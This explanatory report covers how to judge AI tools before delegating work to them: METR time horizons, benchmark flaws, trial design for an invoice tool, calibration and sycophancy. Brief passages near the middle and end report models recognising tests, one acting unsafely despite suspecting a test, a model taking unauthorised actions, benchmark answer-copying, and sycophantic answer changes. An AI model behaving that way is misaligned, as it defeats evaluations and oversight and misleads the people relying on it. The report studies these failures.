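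Errors also tend to recur on the same tasks. When METR tested an agent based on GPT-5 on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, about a third of the tasks succeeded on every attempt, another third failed every time, and the rest had mixed results. Trying again would not help with the tasks that always failed, but a team that kept separate records could identify those tasks and stop delegating them.

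Checking along the way may not make a job more reliable than checking once at the end. If someone checks after every ten steps, and each check catches and repairs 80% of the faulty blocks, the 50-step job comes out right about 91% of the time. One check at the end with the same catch rate gives 92%. The earlier checks may still be worthwhile, because ten steps are easier to review than 50 and less work has to be redone. They are essential before any irreversible step, because an email the agent sent at step 12 cannot be recalled at the final review.

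Each check also takes more work when the task is longer. In a note on the limitations of its measurements, METR (2026) warns that an AI that needs half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complex ways, and that each failure will take more labour to fix. A longer task may therefore raise both p and c.

### How required reliability shortens the task

METR measures an agent's ability by its time horizon, the length of task it is predicted to complete with a given success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person would need, not the time the agent takes. METR suggests picturing that person as a new hire or freelancer, who doesn't know the project as well as an established employee would.

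The 50% horizon gets most of the attention, but a manager would rarely delegate work that fails half the time. Metavert lists both the 50% and 80% horizons, using METR's data as of October 2026.

| Model | Task length at 50% success | Task length at 80% success | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |
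| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 |

Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% makes the tasks a model can handle four to ten times shorter. It can also change which model looks better. At 50% success, Claude Opus 4.6 can handle tasks nearly twice as long as Gemini 3.1 Pro can. At 80%, its tasks are shorter than Gemini's, although the margins of error on the 80% figures overlap heavily. The data did not include both figures for newer models.

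If an agent had the same small risk of failure in every minute of work, its 50% horizon would be about three times its 80% horizon. The ratios above are larger, partly because agents sometimes fail even very short tasks.

The estimation method also exaggerates the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. METR (2026) analyzed its statistical model and found that a few failures on very easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. When METR counted every attempt by Opus 4.6 at a task under 15 minutes as a success, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 and its 80% horizon rose to just over two, cutting the ratio from about ten to a little over four. The figures for long tasks are also uncertain. When METR released the current set of tasks, it had measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 that take eight hours or more, and had estimated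 the rest (METR, 2026). METR considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable, which includes the 17.4 hours in the table.

Even 80% may be much too low. METR's note on limitations says that some tasks need a success rate of at least 98% to be worth automating, particularly if reliability is critical and the result is hard to verify. METR's curve gives the horizon at any success rate r as

horizon at r = 50% horizon × (1/r − 1)^(1/β),

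where β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The figures in the table imply a β of about 0.6 for Opus 4.6 and 0.8 for Mythos Preview. At 98%, their horizons come out at about one minute and eight minutes. These are illustrations, not measurements. METR says that its data cannot support a 99% horizon at all, and the curve is little better supported at 98%.

The accounts team can't apply these times to invoices, because METR's tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear criteria for success. METR also found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by sight. A vendor's claim about how long its agent can work means little without a success rate. An agent that can finish half of the jobs that take a person a day may be suitable for unchecked use only on jobs that take a person a few minutes.

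### Security analysts who kept the verdict

ITPro's *How the rise of the AI ‘agent boss’ is reshaping accountability* describes what looks like this kind of sorting in practice, in a ten-month trial at eSentire, a company that monitors its customers' networks for attacks. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, worked on the analysis. The research paper behind the report, *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025), analyses 3,090 questions that 45 security operations centre (SOC) analysts asked GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024.

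About 31% of the questions were about computer commands, and these typically asked what a command found during an investigation would do. Another 22% asked for help with writing, such as rewording an incident description, and 11% were about code. Only about 4% asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious.

This division fits the criteria well. An analyst who wrote an incident description knows the facts and can see whether a new version has changed them. Analysts can also check an explanation of a command against the command's documentation. But a wrong verdict could let an attacker stay in a customer's network for months, and checking a verdict means doing the investigation. Alexander Feick of eSentire told ITPro that his team learned to break work into small tasks it could verify, and to ask for evidence and alternatives instead of conclusions.

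Singh and colleagues interpret the 4% as a sign that analysts prefer to make their own decisions. That may be right, but they did not interview the analysts, and the rules of the trial could explain part of the figure. GPT-4 had no access to eSentire's systems or the internet, and analysts could not give it confidential data. It would often have lacked the evidence for a verdict, so analysts had little reason to ask for one.

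The 4% also measures only what analysts asked for, which may differ from what influenced them. GPT-4's explanations of commands often described the likely intent behind them and pointed out suspicious behaviour, so an analyst who asked only what a command did could still receive something close to a verdict. The trial did not measure whether the answers were accurate or the investigations any better. The analysts were volunteers at one company, and one person sent about 600 of the questions. The trial shows that professionals can use a tool heavily while rarely asking it to decide, but it does not show that this made their work safer.

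Delegating more of a decision to AI changes which errors matter. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, a 2026 interview study of 25 people in security operations, found that their concern shifted from false alarms to missed attacks as they delegated more. Someone can review and dismiss a false alarm, but a missed attack may leave no alert to review.

eSentire itself now delegates much more. IT Brief Australia reports the company's claim that its platform carries out hundreds of thousands of autonomous investigations and responses, and agrees with senior analysts more than 95% of the time. A disagreement rate of 5% would mean 5,000 disagreements in every 100,000 cases. The claim doesn't specify how many of these were missed attacks and how many were false alarms, or whether the analysts were right. A customer deciding how much to check would need separate error rates for the two, because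 a false alarm may waste half an hour while a missed attack could shut down the business.

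## Running a trial period and judging its results

A trial period can give the accounts team the error rate it needs to apply its checking rule. For a fixed number of cases, people check everything the tool produces and record the errors they find. The team then compares the error rate with its thresholds. If a check catches 80% of errors, these are 3.1% for ordinary invoices and 0.125% for large ones.

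### What a developer's scores are worth

Before a trial, a firm is most likely to see a benchmark score, which is the share of a standard set of tasks that the tool's underlying model got right. Like a reference from a former employer, the score describes different work done under different conditions. It may help the firm choose which tools to try, but it often comes from a company that wants to make a sale.

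The benchmark may also be faulty. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, became a standard measure of how well AI models write code. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having experts screen 1,699 problems, with three people reviewing each. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's later audit of 138 problems that one of its models did not reliably solve. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, about 16% of the full set. Some tests rejected working code because it didn't use a function name that the problem description never mentioned. OpenAI also found that models from three developers could recite parts of the official solutions or problem texts, which means their training data included some of the answers.

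OpenAI advised developers to switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, then audited that one too and withdrew the advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that passes 80% must be passing some of the broken ones. That can happen when a test is too lax or when a model finds an existing solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit that found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. The exact share is uncertain, but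 even the lowest estimate is larger than the gap in scores between many competing products.

Even a sound coding benchmark wouldn't measure how well the tool handles invoices. A benchmark for reading documents would be more relevant, but it wouldn't include this firm's suppliers, order system or instructions to the tool.

### Setting up the trial

The team should write down what counts as an error before anyone sees a result, because people can easily excuse borderline mistakes by a tool they already like. For amounts, an error might be any figure that would make the firm pay the wrong sum. If the tool reports that it can't read an invoice, the team should count that separately, since it takes staff time but doesn't cause a wrong payment. An action the tool had no authority to take, such as emailing a supplier unasked, should count as an error even if it did no harm.

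A definition can be faulty, as the coding benchmarks show. It can be so strict that "3 June" counts as wrong because the answer sheet has "03/06", or so lax that an invoice counts as correct when the amounts match, even if the money would go to the wrong bank account. Trying the definition on 20 old invoices before the trial begins would expose many such problems.

The cases should come from real work, chosen at random across suppliers and weeks. Staff who choose the cases may pick tidy ones. The firm receives 380 ordinary invoices a week, so it could collect 200 in three days, but those days might not include month-end, when the awkward invoices arrive. Random selection also helps because the arithmetic treats the cases as independent. The tool's mistakes tend to depend on the invoice's layout, so 95 invoices from one supplier are closer to one independent case than to 95.

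A random sample will contain few rare or difficult invoices, such as handwritten ones or bills in a foreign currency. The team should test a separate batch of these and record its results separately. Suppose the tool makes 2 errors on 200 random invoices and 6 on 40 chosen for difficulty. These results suggest an error rate of about 1% in normal work and 15% on difficult invoices, which the team should keep checking in full. Combining the two batches would give 8 errors in 240, or 3.3%, which would fail the 3.1% threshold. That rate would overstate the errors in normal work, because difficult invoices are much rarer in the firm's post than in the combined sample.

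Old invoices are convenient for testing, but the team needs to judge the tool on ones that weren't used to set it up. If someone adjusts the instructions until the tool gets last month's invoices right, its score on those invoices will be too high, for much the same reason that a model scores too well on a benchmark that was in its training data.

During the trial, the checker should read the invoice and write down the supplier, amount and due date before seeing the tool's note. Seeing the tool's answer first makes it easier to accept a plausible mistake, and a trial can count only the errors that checkers catch. If checkers catch 80% of errors, the team would need about 120 cases in which they found no errors to learn as much as it would from 95 cases that actually had none. If they catch 40%, it would need about 240.

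OpenAI used this order in its audit of SWE-bench Pro. Five engineers reviewed each suspect task and formed a judgement from the problem, the tests and the reference solution before they looked at the automated analysis. They then sent disagreements and doubtful cases for further review. The engineers identified 249 broken tasks, compared with 200 for the automated process. Nobody ran the audit in the reverse order, so it doesn't show how much the order mattered, but it does show that the procedure is workable on a few hundred cases.

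This procedure is affordable because a trial is short. If writing down an answer first doubles the cost of a check to $10, a trial of 200 invoices costs $2,000, the same as one ordinary week of checking everything. When the checker and the tool disagree, a third person should reread the invoice, because the checker may be wrong.

The team should record every case, including the correct ones, because it needs the total to calculate an error rate. Each entry should give the type of task, the supplier, the version of the tool, both answers and the final verdict. The team should also total the results separately for each task, because an overall average can hide a high error rate on one of them. Suppose the tool produces 600 outputs, 200 on each of three tasks, and makes 12 errors, for an overall error rate of 2%. If ten of those errors are missed duplicates, the tool is wrong 5% of the time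 when checking for duplicates and 0.5% of the time on the other two tasks.

Last, the team sets the pass mark before the trial starts, deciding how many cases to check and how many errors to accept. A team that extends the trial whenever the tool fails will pass too many bad tools. For example, a team might require no errors in 95 cases, but extend the trial to 150 cases if the tool fails and allow one error in total, then extend it to 200 and allow two. A tool whose true error rate is exactly 3.1% would pass this trial about 9% of the time, compared with about 5% if the team had chosen only one of these tests beforehand.

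### How many cases are enough

Those numbers come from a short calculation. If the tool's true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance that n cases are all clean is (1 − p)^n. A high error rate makes a long clean run unlikely, so the team can look for the rate at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

If n cases produce no errors, the error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This is called the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming no deaths or even no complications in their series of operations. They give it for series of more than 30 patients. A surgeon with 60 operations and no deaths could claim only that the death rate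 was probably below 5%.

For the 3.1% threshold, the team needs about 95 cases without an error. If it allows an error or two, it needs more cases to reach the same confidence.

| Errors allowed | Ordinary invoices needed (3.1% threshold) | Chance that a tool with a 1% error rate passes on ordinary invoices | Large invoices needed (0.125% threshold) | Weeks to collect the large invoices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
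| 0 | 95 | 38% | 2,400 | 120 |
| 1 | 150 | 56% | 3,800 | 190 |
| 2 | 200 | 68% | 5,000 | 250 |

The three trials on ordinary invoices are equally likely to pass a tool whose error rate is at the threshold, but they differ widely in how often they pass a good tool. A tool with a 1% error rate is good enough to leave unchecked on ordinary invoices, yet it would fail the shortest trial more than half the time. The team would then keep spending $1,900 a week to check 380 invoices. The longest trial is probably the best choice here, because the extra 105 cases cost about $1,050 even at the higher price per check.

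But only 20 large invoices arrive each week, so collecting 2,400 would take more than two years, and the vendor would probably have replaced the model by then. The firm's old invoices don't help much either, because a full year contains only 1,040 large ones. The team should therefore keep every large invoice under full review, which costs just $100 a week.

Ordinary invoices may be a poor guide to the tool's error rate on large ones, which may run to more pages or involve staged payments. The tool reads amounts in the same way on both, and counting ordinary invoices towards the 2,400 would provide enough cases in under seven weeks. But the threshold is so low that a small difference in error rate would matter. If the tool misread 0.5% of large invoices, its error rate would be four times the threshold, but it would make only one error every ten weeks.

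### Carrying evidence over from a similar task

Using evidence from one task to judge another isn't always a mistake, and Bayesian statistics provides a way to do it openly. The team states what it believed about the error rate before the trial, called the prior, and the trial results then revise it. A convenient form for the prior is a beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), which is roughly equivalent to having already seen a errors in a + b cases. Its mean is a ÷ (a + b). After r errors in n new cases, it becomes

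Beta(a + r, b + n − r).

A team with no earlier evidence might start from Beta(1, 1), which treats every error rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After 95 clean cases, this becomes Beta(1, 96). The expected error rate is then 1 ÷ 97, or about 1%, and there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below 3.1%. The rule of three gives almost the same bound.

A different prior can change the answer a lot. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, consider a new contrast agent, a substance given to patients before a scan. The old agent causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients, and the new one has caused none in 167. The rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 1.8% on the new agent's risk. Someone who expects the new agent to be about as risky as the old one, and is 95% sure that its risk is less than five times as high, has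 a prior of about Beta(0.042, 27.96). With that prior, the 95% upper bound after the 167 patients is only 0.11%.

This prior is equivalent to only 28 imaginary patients, but it cuts the bound to about a sixteenth. When the real cases contain no errors, the result depends heavily on how many imaginary errors the prior includes. This prior includes 0.042 of an error, while Beta(1, 1) includes one. Winkler and colleagues show that even priors meant to express no opinion can give very different results. After 20 cases with no errors, some of these priors put the bound near zero, while Beta(1, 1) puts it at 13.3%.

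Suppose the accounts team has found an error rate of about 1% on invoice amounts and now wants the tool to read credit notes, the documents suppliers issue to reduce a bill. The team starts from Beta(1, 99), as if it had already seen one error in 100 credit notes. After 50 credit notes without an error, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is 2.0%, well below the 3.1% threshold. If the team had started from Beta(1, 1), the bound would be 5.7%.

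Beta(1, 99) already has a bound of 3.0% on its own, so the tool would have passed before reading any credit notes. The borrowed record can also hide a bad result. If the tool got 4 of the 50 wrong, its error rate in the trial would be 8%, but the expected rate with this prior would be 5 ÷ 150, or 3.3%, barely above the threshold.

A team can reasonably carry evidence over from one task to another when the model and instructions are the same, the documents are similar, and there is some reason to expect the same mistakes on both. AI ability is so uneven that two jobs looking equally easy to a person isn't reason enough. For example, a minus sign that any clerk would notice could make credit notes much harder for the tool than invoices. The team should calculate the result with and without the borrowed evidence. If the tool passes only with it, the pass depends on the prior, and the team needs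 more cases.

Winkler and colleagues also object to the 95% bound itself. Their interest began when Smith's newborn daughter became the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule of three's upper bound for the rate of false alarms, they calculated a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder. Using the expected rate instead, with a prior based on what they knew about the test, they got 5.3%. The supposedly cautious upper bound had made the danger look about a third as large. They recommend using all the available information and choosing a summary that suits the decision.

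Their argument applies to the checking rule, which compares average costs and so depends on the expected error rate. Starting from Beta(1, 1), that rate falls below 3.1% after only 31 clean cases. The 95% standard therefore requires about three times as many clean cases as the cost calculation does. It still seems sensible for a first trial, because Beta(1, 1) is an arbitrary starting point, the cases are never quite independent and the checkers will miss a few errors. The choice doesn't affect large invoices, which would need about 800 clean cases, or 40 weeks' worth, even under the looser standard.

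### What a clean record leaves open

A tool can pass a well-designed trial and still make rare, expensive mistakes. If it puts the wrong bank account on one invoice in 1,000, a trial of 200 invoices has an 82% chance of including no such mistake. In a firm that handles 400 invoices a week, the mistake would occur about once every two and a half weeks. A longer trial would help, but if a single failure could be ruinous, no affordable trial will be long enough. In that case, the firm needs a safeguard that doesn't depend on the tool's record, such as a program that compares every bank account with the approved list.

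The result also applies only to the kinds of case in the trial. A tool that made no errors on invoices from 40 suppliers may still make errors on those from a forty-first whose layout is unlike any of the others, and the 3/n bound doesn't account for this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that an absence of observed failures in the company's own tests does not establish reliability across settings. Sampling after the trial can catch some of these cases, but the team should also review every invoice of a new kind until the tool has a record on that kind.

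A less familiar problem is that AI models can often recognise a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts from 413 tests and 333 real uses and asked which were tests. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the newest model in each commercial family scored highest in that family. The models were answering a direct question, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would notice a test unprompted or behave differently if they did.

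*SayDo* (2026), which tests the safety of models in conversation and in control of robots, looked for signs in the models' visible reasoning that they suspected a test during hazardous tasks. Such suspicion appeared in 19% of cases where the model gave a single response and 6% of those where it acted step by step and saw the results. Most of these cases came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which behaved unsafely in 24% of the cases where it suspected a test and 39% of the others. The two other openly available models also behaved unsafely less often when they suspected a test. This is only a correlation. In one case, a model reasoned that it was probably in a test where the right answer was to refuse, then carried out the hazardous instruction anyway.

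*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue a safety assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. This risk is probably small for an invoice tool, and using real invoices in the normal workflow removes most of the clues that it is being tested. The team should avoid putting the trial in a folder called "test", and should trust results from invented invoices less than results from real ones.

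Good work is also weak evidence that a tool will stay within its authority. In 2026, OpenAI gave some staff limited access to a model that could work alone for long periods and had recently disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model took actions its users had not authorised, which the company's earlier tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and added monitoring before restoring limited use. It concluded that no fixed set of tests can cover every behaviour.

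The model's ability was part of the problem, because it kept trying where earlier models would have stopped. The accounts team's tool does much simpler work, but the team should still keep separate records of whether it stays within its permissions and whether it reads amounts correctly.

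## What a tool's confidence and explanations reveal about its reliability

A trial gives the accounts team an average error rate for each task, but it doesn't show which of this week's notes contain errors. When a new clerk hesitates over an amount, gives a muddled reason for it or admits to guessing, the supervisor gets some clues about where to look. AI tools produce similar signals, such as confidence scores, explanations and apologies. A signal helps only if it differs between right and wrong outputs, and the team can't assume that it does just because a person's would.

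### Calibrated confidence

A tool's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the tool is right. Of the answers it gives at 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. One wrong answer at 80% confidence doesn't show that the tool is miscalibrated, since one in five should be wrong. You can only judge calibration over a group of answers.

Suppose two tools each draft 400 notes on ordinary invoices and attach a confidence score to each one.

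| Stated confidence | Notes | Correct, tool A | Correct, tool B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 300 | 297 (99%) | 288 (96%) |
| 90% | 60 | 54 (90%) | 57 (95%) |
| 80% | 40 | 32 (80%) | 38 (95%) |

Both tools make 17 errors in 400 notes, but only tool A is calibrated. If the team checks only the 100 notes with 80% or 90% confidence, it will review 14 of tool A's errors but only 5 of tool B's. Tool A's error rate on the other 300 notes is 1%, below the 3.1% threshold for checking, so the team can skip checking those. Tool B's error rate is at least 4% in every group, so the team has to check all 400 notes. If each check costs $5 and catches 80% of errors, the total cost of checks and missed errors is $1,660 for tool A and $2,680 for tool B.

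Besides being calibrated, a tool's confidence scores need to differ between reliable and unreliable outputs, a property that Lee and See, writing about people's trust, call resolution. A tool that gave every note 96% confidence would be almost perfectly calibrated here, but its scores wouldn't help anyone choose which notes to check.

The team can build this table from its own trial, but results from small groups can be misleading. Even if a tool's 80% scores are exactly right, a group of 40 such notes could easily contain between 27 and 37 correct ones.

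### How well models' confidence matches their accuracy

Most general-purpose AI models will state their confidence as a percentage if asked. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and asked how likely each of their answers was to be right. It graded them by Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). For an answer given at 90%, the squared gap is 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so lower scores are better. With four options per question, someone who guessed at random and always said 25% would score 0.1875.

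Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, but five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 and gave nearly all its answers either about 25% confidence or more than 80%. It was also one of the newest Google models in the test, so a newer model isn't necessarily better calibrated. A human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105, but one person's score is weak evidence about people in general.

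ffrench-Constant and colleagues stress that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was not the best calibrated. That is a weak example, since its score is the same as the winner's to three decimal places. The Brier score also rewards accuracy as well as calibration. Their better evidence is that some reasonably accurate models still did worse than the random guesser.

Calibration also depends on how hard the questions are. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. On average the models were 88% confident and 79% correct. They were most overconfident on hard questions and tended to be underconfident on easy ones, a pattern that psychologists also find in people. When asked to guess someone's age at death to within a year, the models were 34% confident on average, but their true chance of success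 was under 10%.

The two leading models in ConfidenceBench also did badly on harder material. Scale AI publishes results for Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions, and calculates a calibration error from each model's stated confidence. According to February 2026 figures reproduced on a wiki page about the benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 46% of the time with a calibration error of 50 points, and Claude Opus 4.6 was right 34% of the time with an error of 46. The measure doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, but a model that is right about a third of the time is unlikely to be underconfident by 46 points. Mistakes in the benchmark's answers may inflate these errors somewhat. Even so, a tool whose confidence is accurate on clean printed invoices could be badly overconfident on handwritten ones, where the team most needs a warning.

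Part of the trouble may be how models produce the percentage. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models have well-calibrated internal information about whether an answer is right, but that their stated confidence is almost unrelated to it. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, traced inflated confidence in two models to a small set of internal components, and improved calibration by adjusting them while the models ran. Users of a commercial product can't make such adjustments, but they can ask the vendor where its confidence score comes from. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) notes that small models state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. A score calculated from the probabilities a model assigns to its possible next words separates right answers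 from wrong ones much better.

Developers say they want their models to express uncertainty better. Anthropic publishes a constitution describing how its Claude models should behave. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's test report on Claude Mythos Preview, lists calibration among the forms of honesty that Anthropic assesses under adherence to the constitution. Calibration here means that the model should express appropriate uncertainty and not guess when its confidence is low. The 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, ranked a confident wrong answer as worse than no answer.

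In its own tests, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview was more honest than its other Claude models by nearly every measure. This is progress, but a firm deciding which invoices to leave unchecked needs to know how often the tool is right at each level of confidence on the firm's own invoices.

### How people respond to stated confidence

People act on confidence scores, including inaccurate ones. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles. After answering each puzzle, participants saw advice from a simulated AI, labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The advice was right half the time. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the labels matched the advice (high confidence when right, low when wrong), but by 2 points when the labels were reversed.

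Participants lost more by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice. Most kept their initial answer when it was right and the AI was confidently wrong, but most also kept it when it was wrong and the AI was right with low confidence. Users therefore lose much of the benefit of a tool's accuracy when the tool is underconfident.

These figures probably overstate what a real score can do. Fregosi and colleagues call a label "calibrated" if it suits that one piece of advice, so in those cases the label revealed whether the AI was right. Overall, the high and low labels correctly indicated whether the AI was right in 8 of 15 cases, barely better than chance. Participants saw both calibrated and miscalibrated labels in the same session and still followed them. The puzzles also differed between conditions, so differences in difficulty could explain some of the gap.

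Confident errors can also make people worse at using the tool later. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues describe a betting game with 60 questions. For each question, participants saw a simulated AI's answer and its confidence, bet up to 10 cents on whether the answer was right, and then found out if it was. The questions had invented premises, so nobody could look up the answers.

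For one group, the AI's confidence was informative on every question. A second group had ten questions like these, then five wrong answers given with 70% to 100% confidence, then 45 more questions like the first ten. After the five errors, the second group bet 5 cents on average, compared with 7 in the first group, and judged the AI's answers correctly 78% of the time, compared with 89%. They won 4.0 cents per question instead of 5.2. When the five answers were instead correct but given with low confidence, winnings fell slightly less, to 4.2 cents.

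Recovery was slow, and bets were still lower at the end of the game. But a game lasted about seven minutes on average, so it can't show how long the effect would last in an office. The participants' caution was reasonable, because they had just seen the AI be wrong five times in a row at high confidence and couldn't know that its confidence scores would be reliable from then on.

The distrust also spread to other kinds of question. In a version with trivia and mathematics questions, confident errors on one kind lowered bets on that kind by 0.9 cents and bets on the other by 0.5 cents. A few confident errors about due dates could lead the accounts team to recheck amounts that the tool reads accurately. If the team kept separate error records for dates and amounts, it could see whether the extra checks were worth making.

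### Telling users about a tool's limits

A vendor could instead tell users in advance where a tool is weak. Ventura and colleagues tested this in the skin-lesion experiment by giving participants one of five introductions to the AI. One group saw no example predictions. Three groups saw two examples, which were both confident, both unconfident, or one of each. The fifth group saw one of each and learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's output, even though the lesion was the same.

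The warning had only a small effect. The group shown the AI's limitations differed from the group shown no examples in how much it trusted individual predictions and how accurate it thought they were. The groups also differed in how closely their trust matched the AI's performance on three of six performance measures, and in how closely their accuracy estimates matched it on four. Their general trust in the system did not differ once the researchers accounted for people's earlier attitudes to AI. Whether the examples showed the AI at its most or least confident made no difference.

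Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. The set of 15 cases a person saw explained about a third of the variation in calibration, and the introduction added about 3%. But they measured calibration as the gap between a person's rating and the AI's performance on that set. Because performance differed between sets, the gap would have differed even if everyone had given the same rating. The set explained 6% to 7% of the variation in the ratings themselves, and the introduction added about 5%, so the two influences look much closer in size.

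A warning is probably more useful to the person who designs the checks than to each person who reads the output. If the vendor says its tool misreads blurred scans, the accounts team can send every blurred scan for full review, so nobody has to remember the warning while reading hundreds of notes a week.

### Explanations, citations and fluent prose

An AI tool's explanation is more output from the same model and may not describe how the tool reached its answer, whereas a colleague's reasons show a supervisor how the colleague reached theirs. The tool's explanation can still help if it gives the reader something to check. "Due 14 June, from the line below the supplier's address" takes a few seconds to compare with the invoice. "The due date is consistent with the supplier's usual terms" sounds just as careful, but checking it means looking up those terms.

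*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) measured how much more persuasive an AI's answer is when the AI gives reasons for it. Students answered questions about science, logic and probability, then received advice from an AI that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. In one experiment, some students discussed each question with the AI and others saw only a one-line hint giving its answer. On the final question, the AI always argued against a correct answer that the student was very confident in. It persuaded 42% of the students who discussed the question with it and 17% of those who saw only the hint.

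In the earlier rounds, when the AI was sometimes right, its reasons also helped students tell true answers from false ones. Among students who never learned the correct answers, those in conversation with the AI switched to its answer 81% of the time when it was true and 48% when it was false. With bare hints, the rates were 25% and 32%, so conversation also led students to accept more false answers.

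An AI's explanation seems more likely to help readers find an error when they already know something about the subject. Across the four experiments, the AI was about 17 points more likely to persuade participants of a true answer than a false one when they started out 90% confident in their own answer. The difference was about one point for those who started out 50% confident. A clerk who knows a supplier's terms may spot a bad explanation of them, but may find a wrong explanation of an unfamiliar tax rule as convincing as a right one.

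Bad explanations can also lead people to reject good advice. Fregosi and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which misleading explanations made some users believe wrong advice. They also cite others in which incoherent or irrelevant explanations made users so wary that they ignored correct advice.

A citation can reveal an error only if someone opens the source, which is more likely with a link to the exact page than with a bare title. A note with six links that nobody follows is no better verified than a note with none, though it may look more trustworthy. Fluent prose is even less help in judging whether an answer is right. In the consulting experiment, the groups with GPT-4 wrote more coherent answers but got fewer of them right.

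### Why "are you sure?" is a poor test

Supervisors often test a new colleague's answer by questioning it. Someone who has checked a figure will usually defend it, and an admission of error is believable partly because the person has something to lose by making it. An AI tool loses nothing by apologising. It may also be sycophantic, meaning that it tends to agree with or flatter the user. One likely cause is that developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often prefer answers that agree with them. A sycophantic tool may change its answer simply because the user asks "are you sure?"

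Suppose the tool gets 8 of 400 notes wrong, and a clerk questions all 400. If the tool withdraws half of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, it will withdraw 43 answers, 39 of them correct. It will assure the clerk that the other four wrong answers are right. Questioning the tool would create far more work than it saves, and might introduce new errors.

A tool that never gives way is no easier to test, because it may be defending a false answer. Jones and colleagues found that their AI abandoned the answer it had been arguing for in 8% of conversations where that answer was false and in only one of 1,467 where it was true. Giving way was a strong sign of a wrong answer, but the AI defended most false answers to the end. GPT-5, which the researchers used in the last experiment, never gave way in 702 conversations. These models had instructions to hold their position, so the figures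 don't show how a tool would respond when it had made an unintended mistake.

The same study suggests that flattery deserves some suspicion. When the AI flattered a participant in its first message, its odds of persuading that person were about two and a half times as high. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the difference.

Developers test for these problems too. Anthropic's test report on Claude Opus 4.5 lists investigations of sycophancy, and its tests of Mythos Preview covered whether the model gives in under pressure. A user can avoid much of the difficulty by asking a question that doesn't suggest doubt. For example, the clerk could ask "Which line of the invoice shows the due date?" and then look at that line. The clerk could also submit the invoice again in a new conversation, without mentioning the first answer. Someone should check the invoice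 if the two answers differ, but even matching answers may be wrong, because the tool can make the same mistake twice.

### Learning from outcomes

People might still learn how good a tool is by using it, even if none of these signals is dependable. Jones and colleagues tested this in their third experiment, with 420 students. The AI got the first four questions either all right or all wrong, and half of the students learned the correct answer after each one. The AI then got the fifth question wrong. The students had first answered that question correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, and the table shows how many then accepted the AI's wrong answer.

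| Form of advice | Correct answers shown? | After four right answers | After four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint | No | 19% | 16% |

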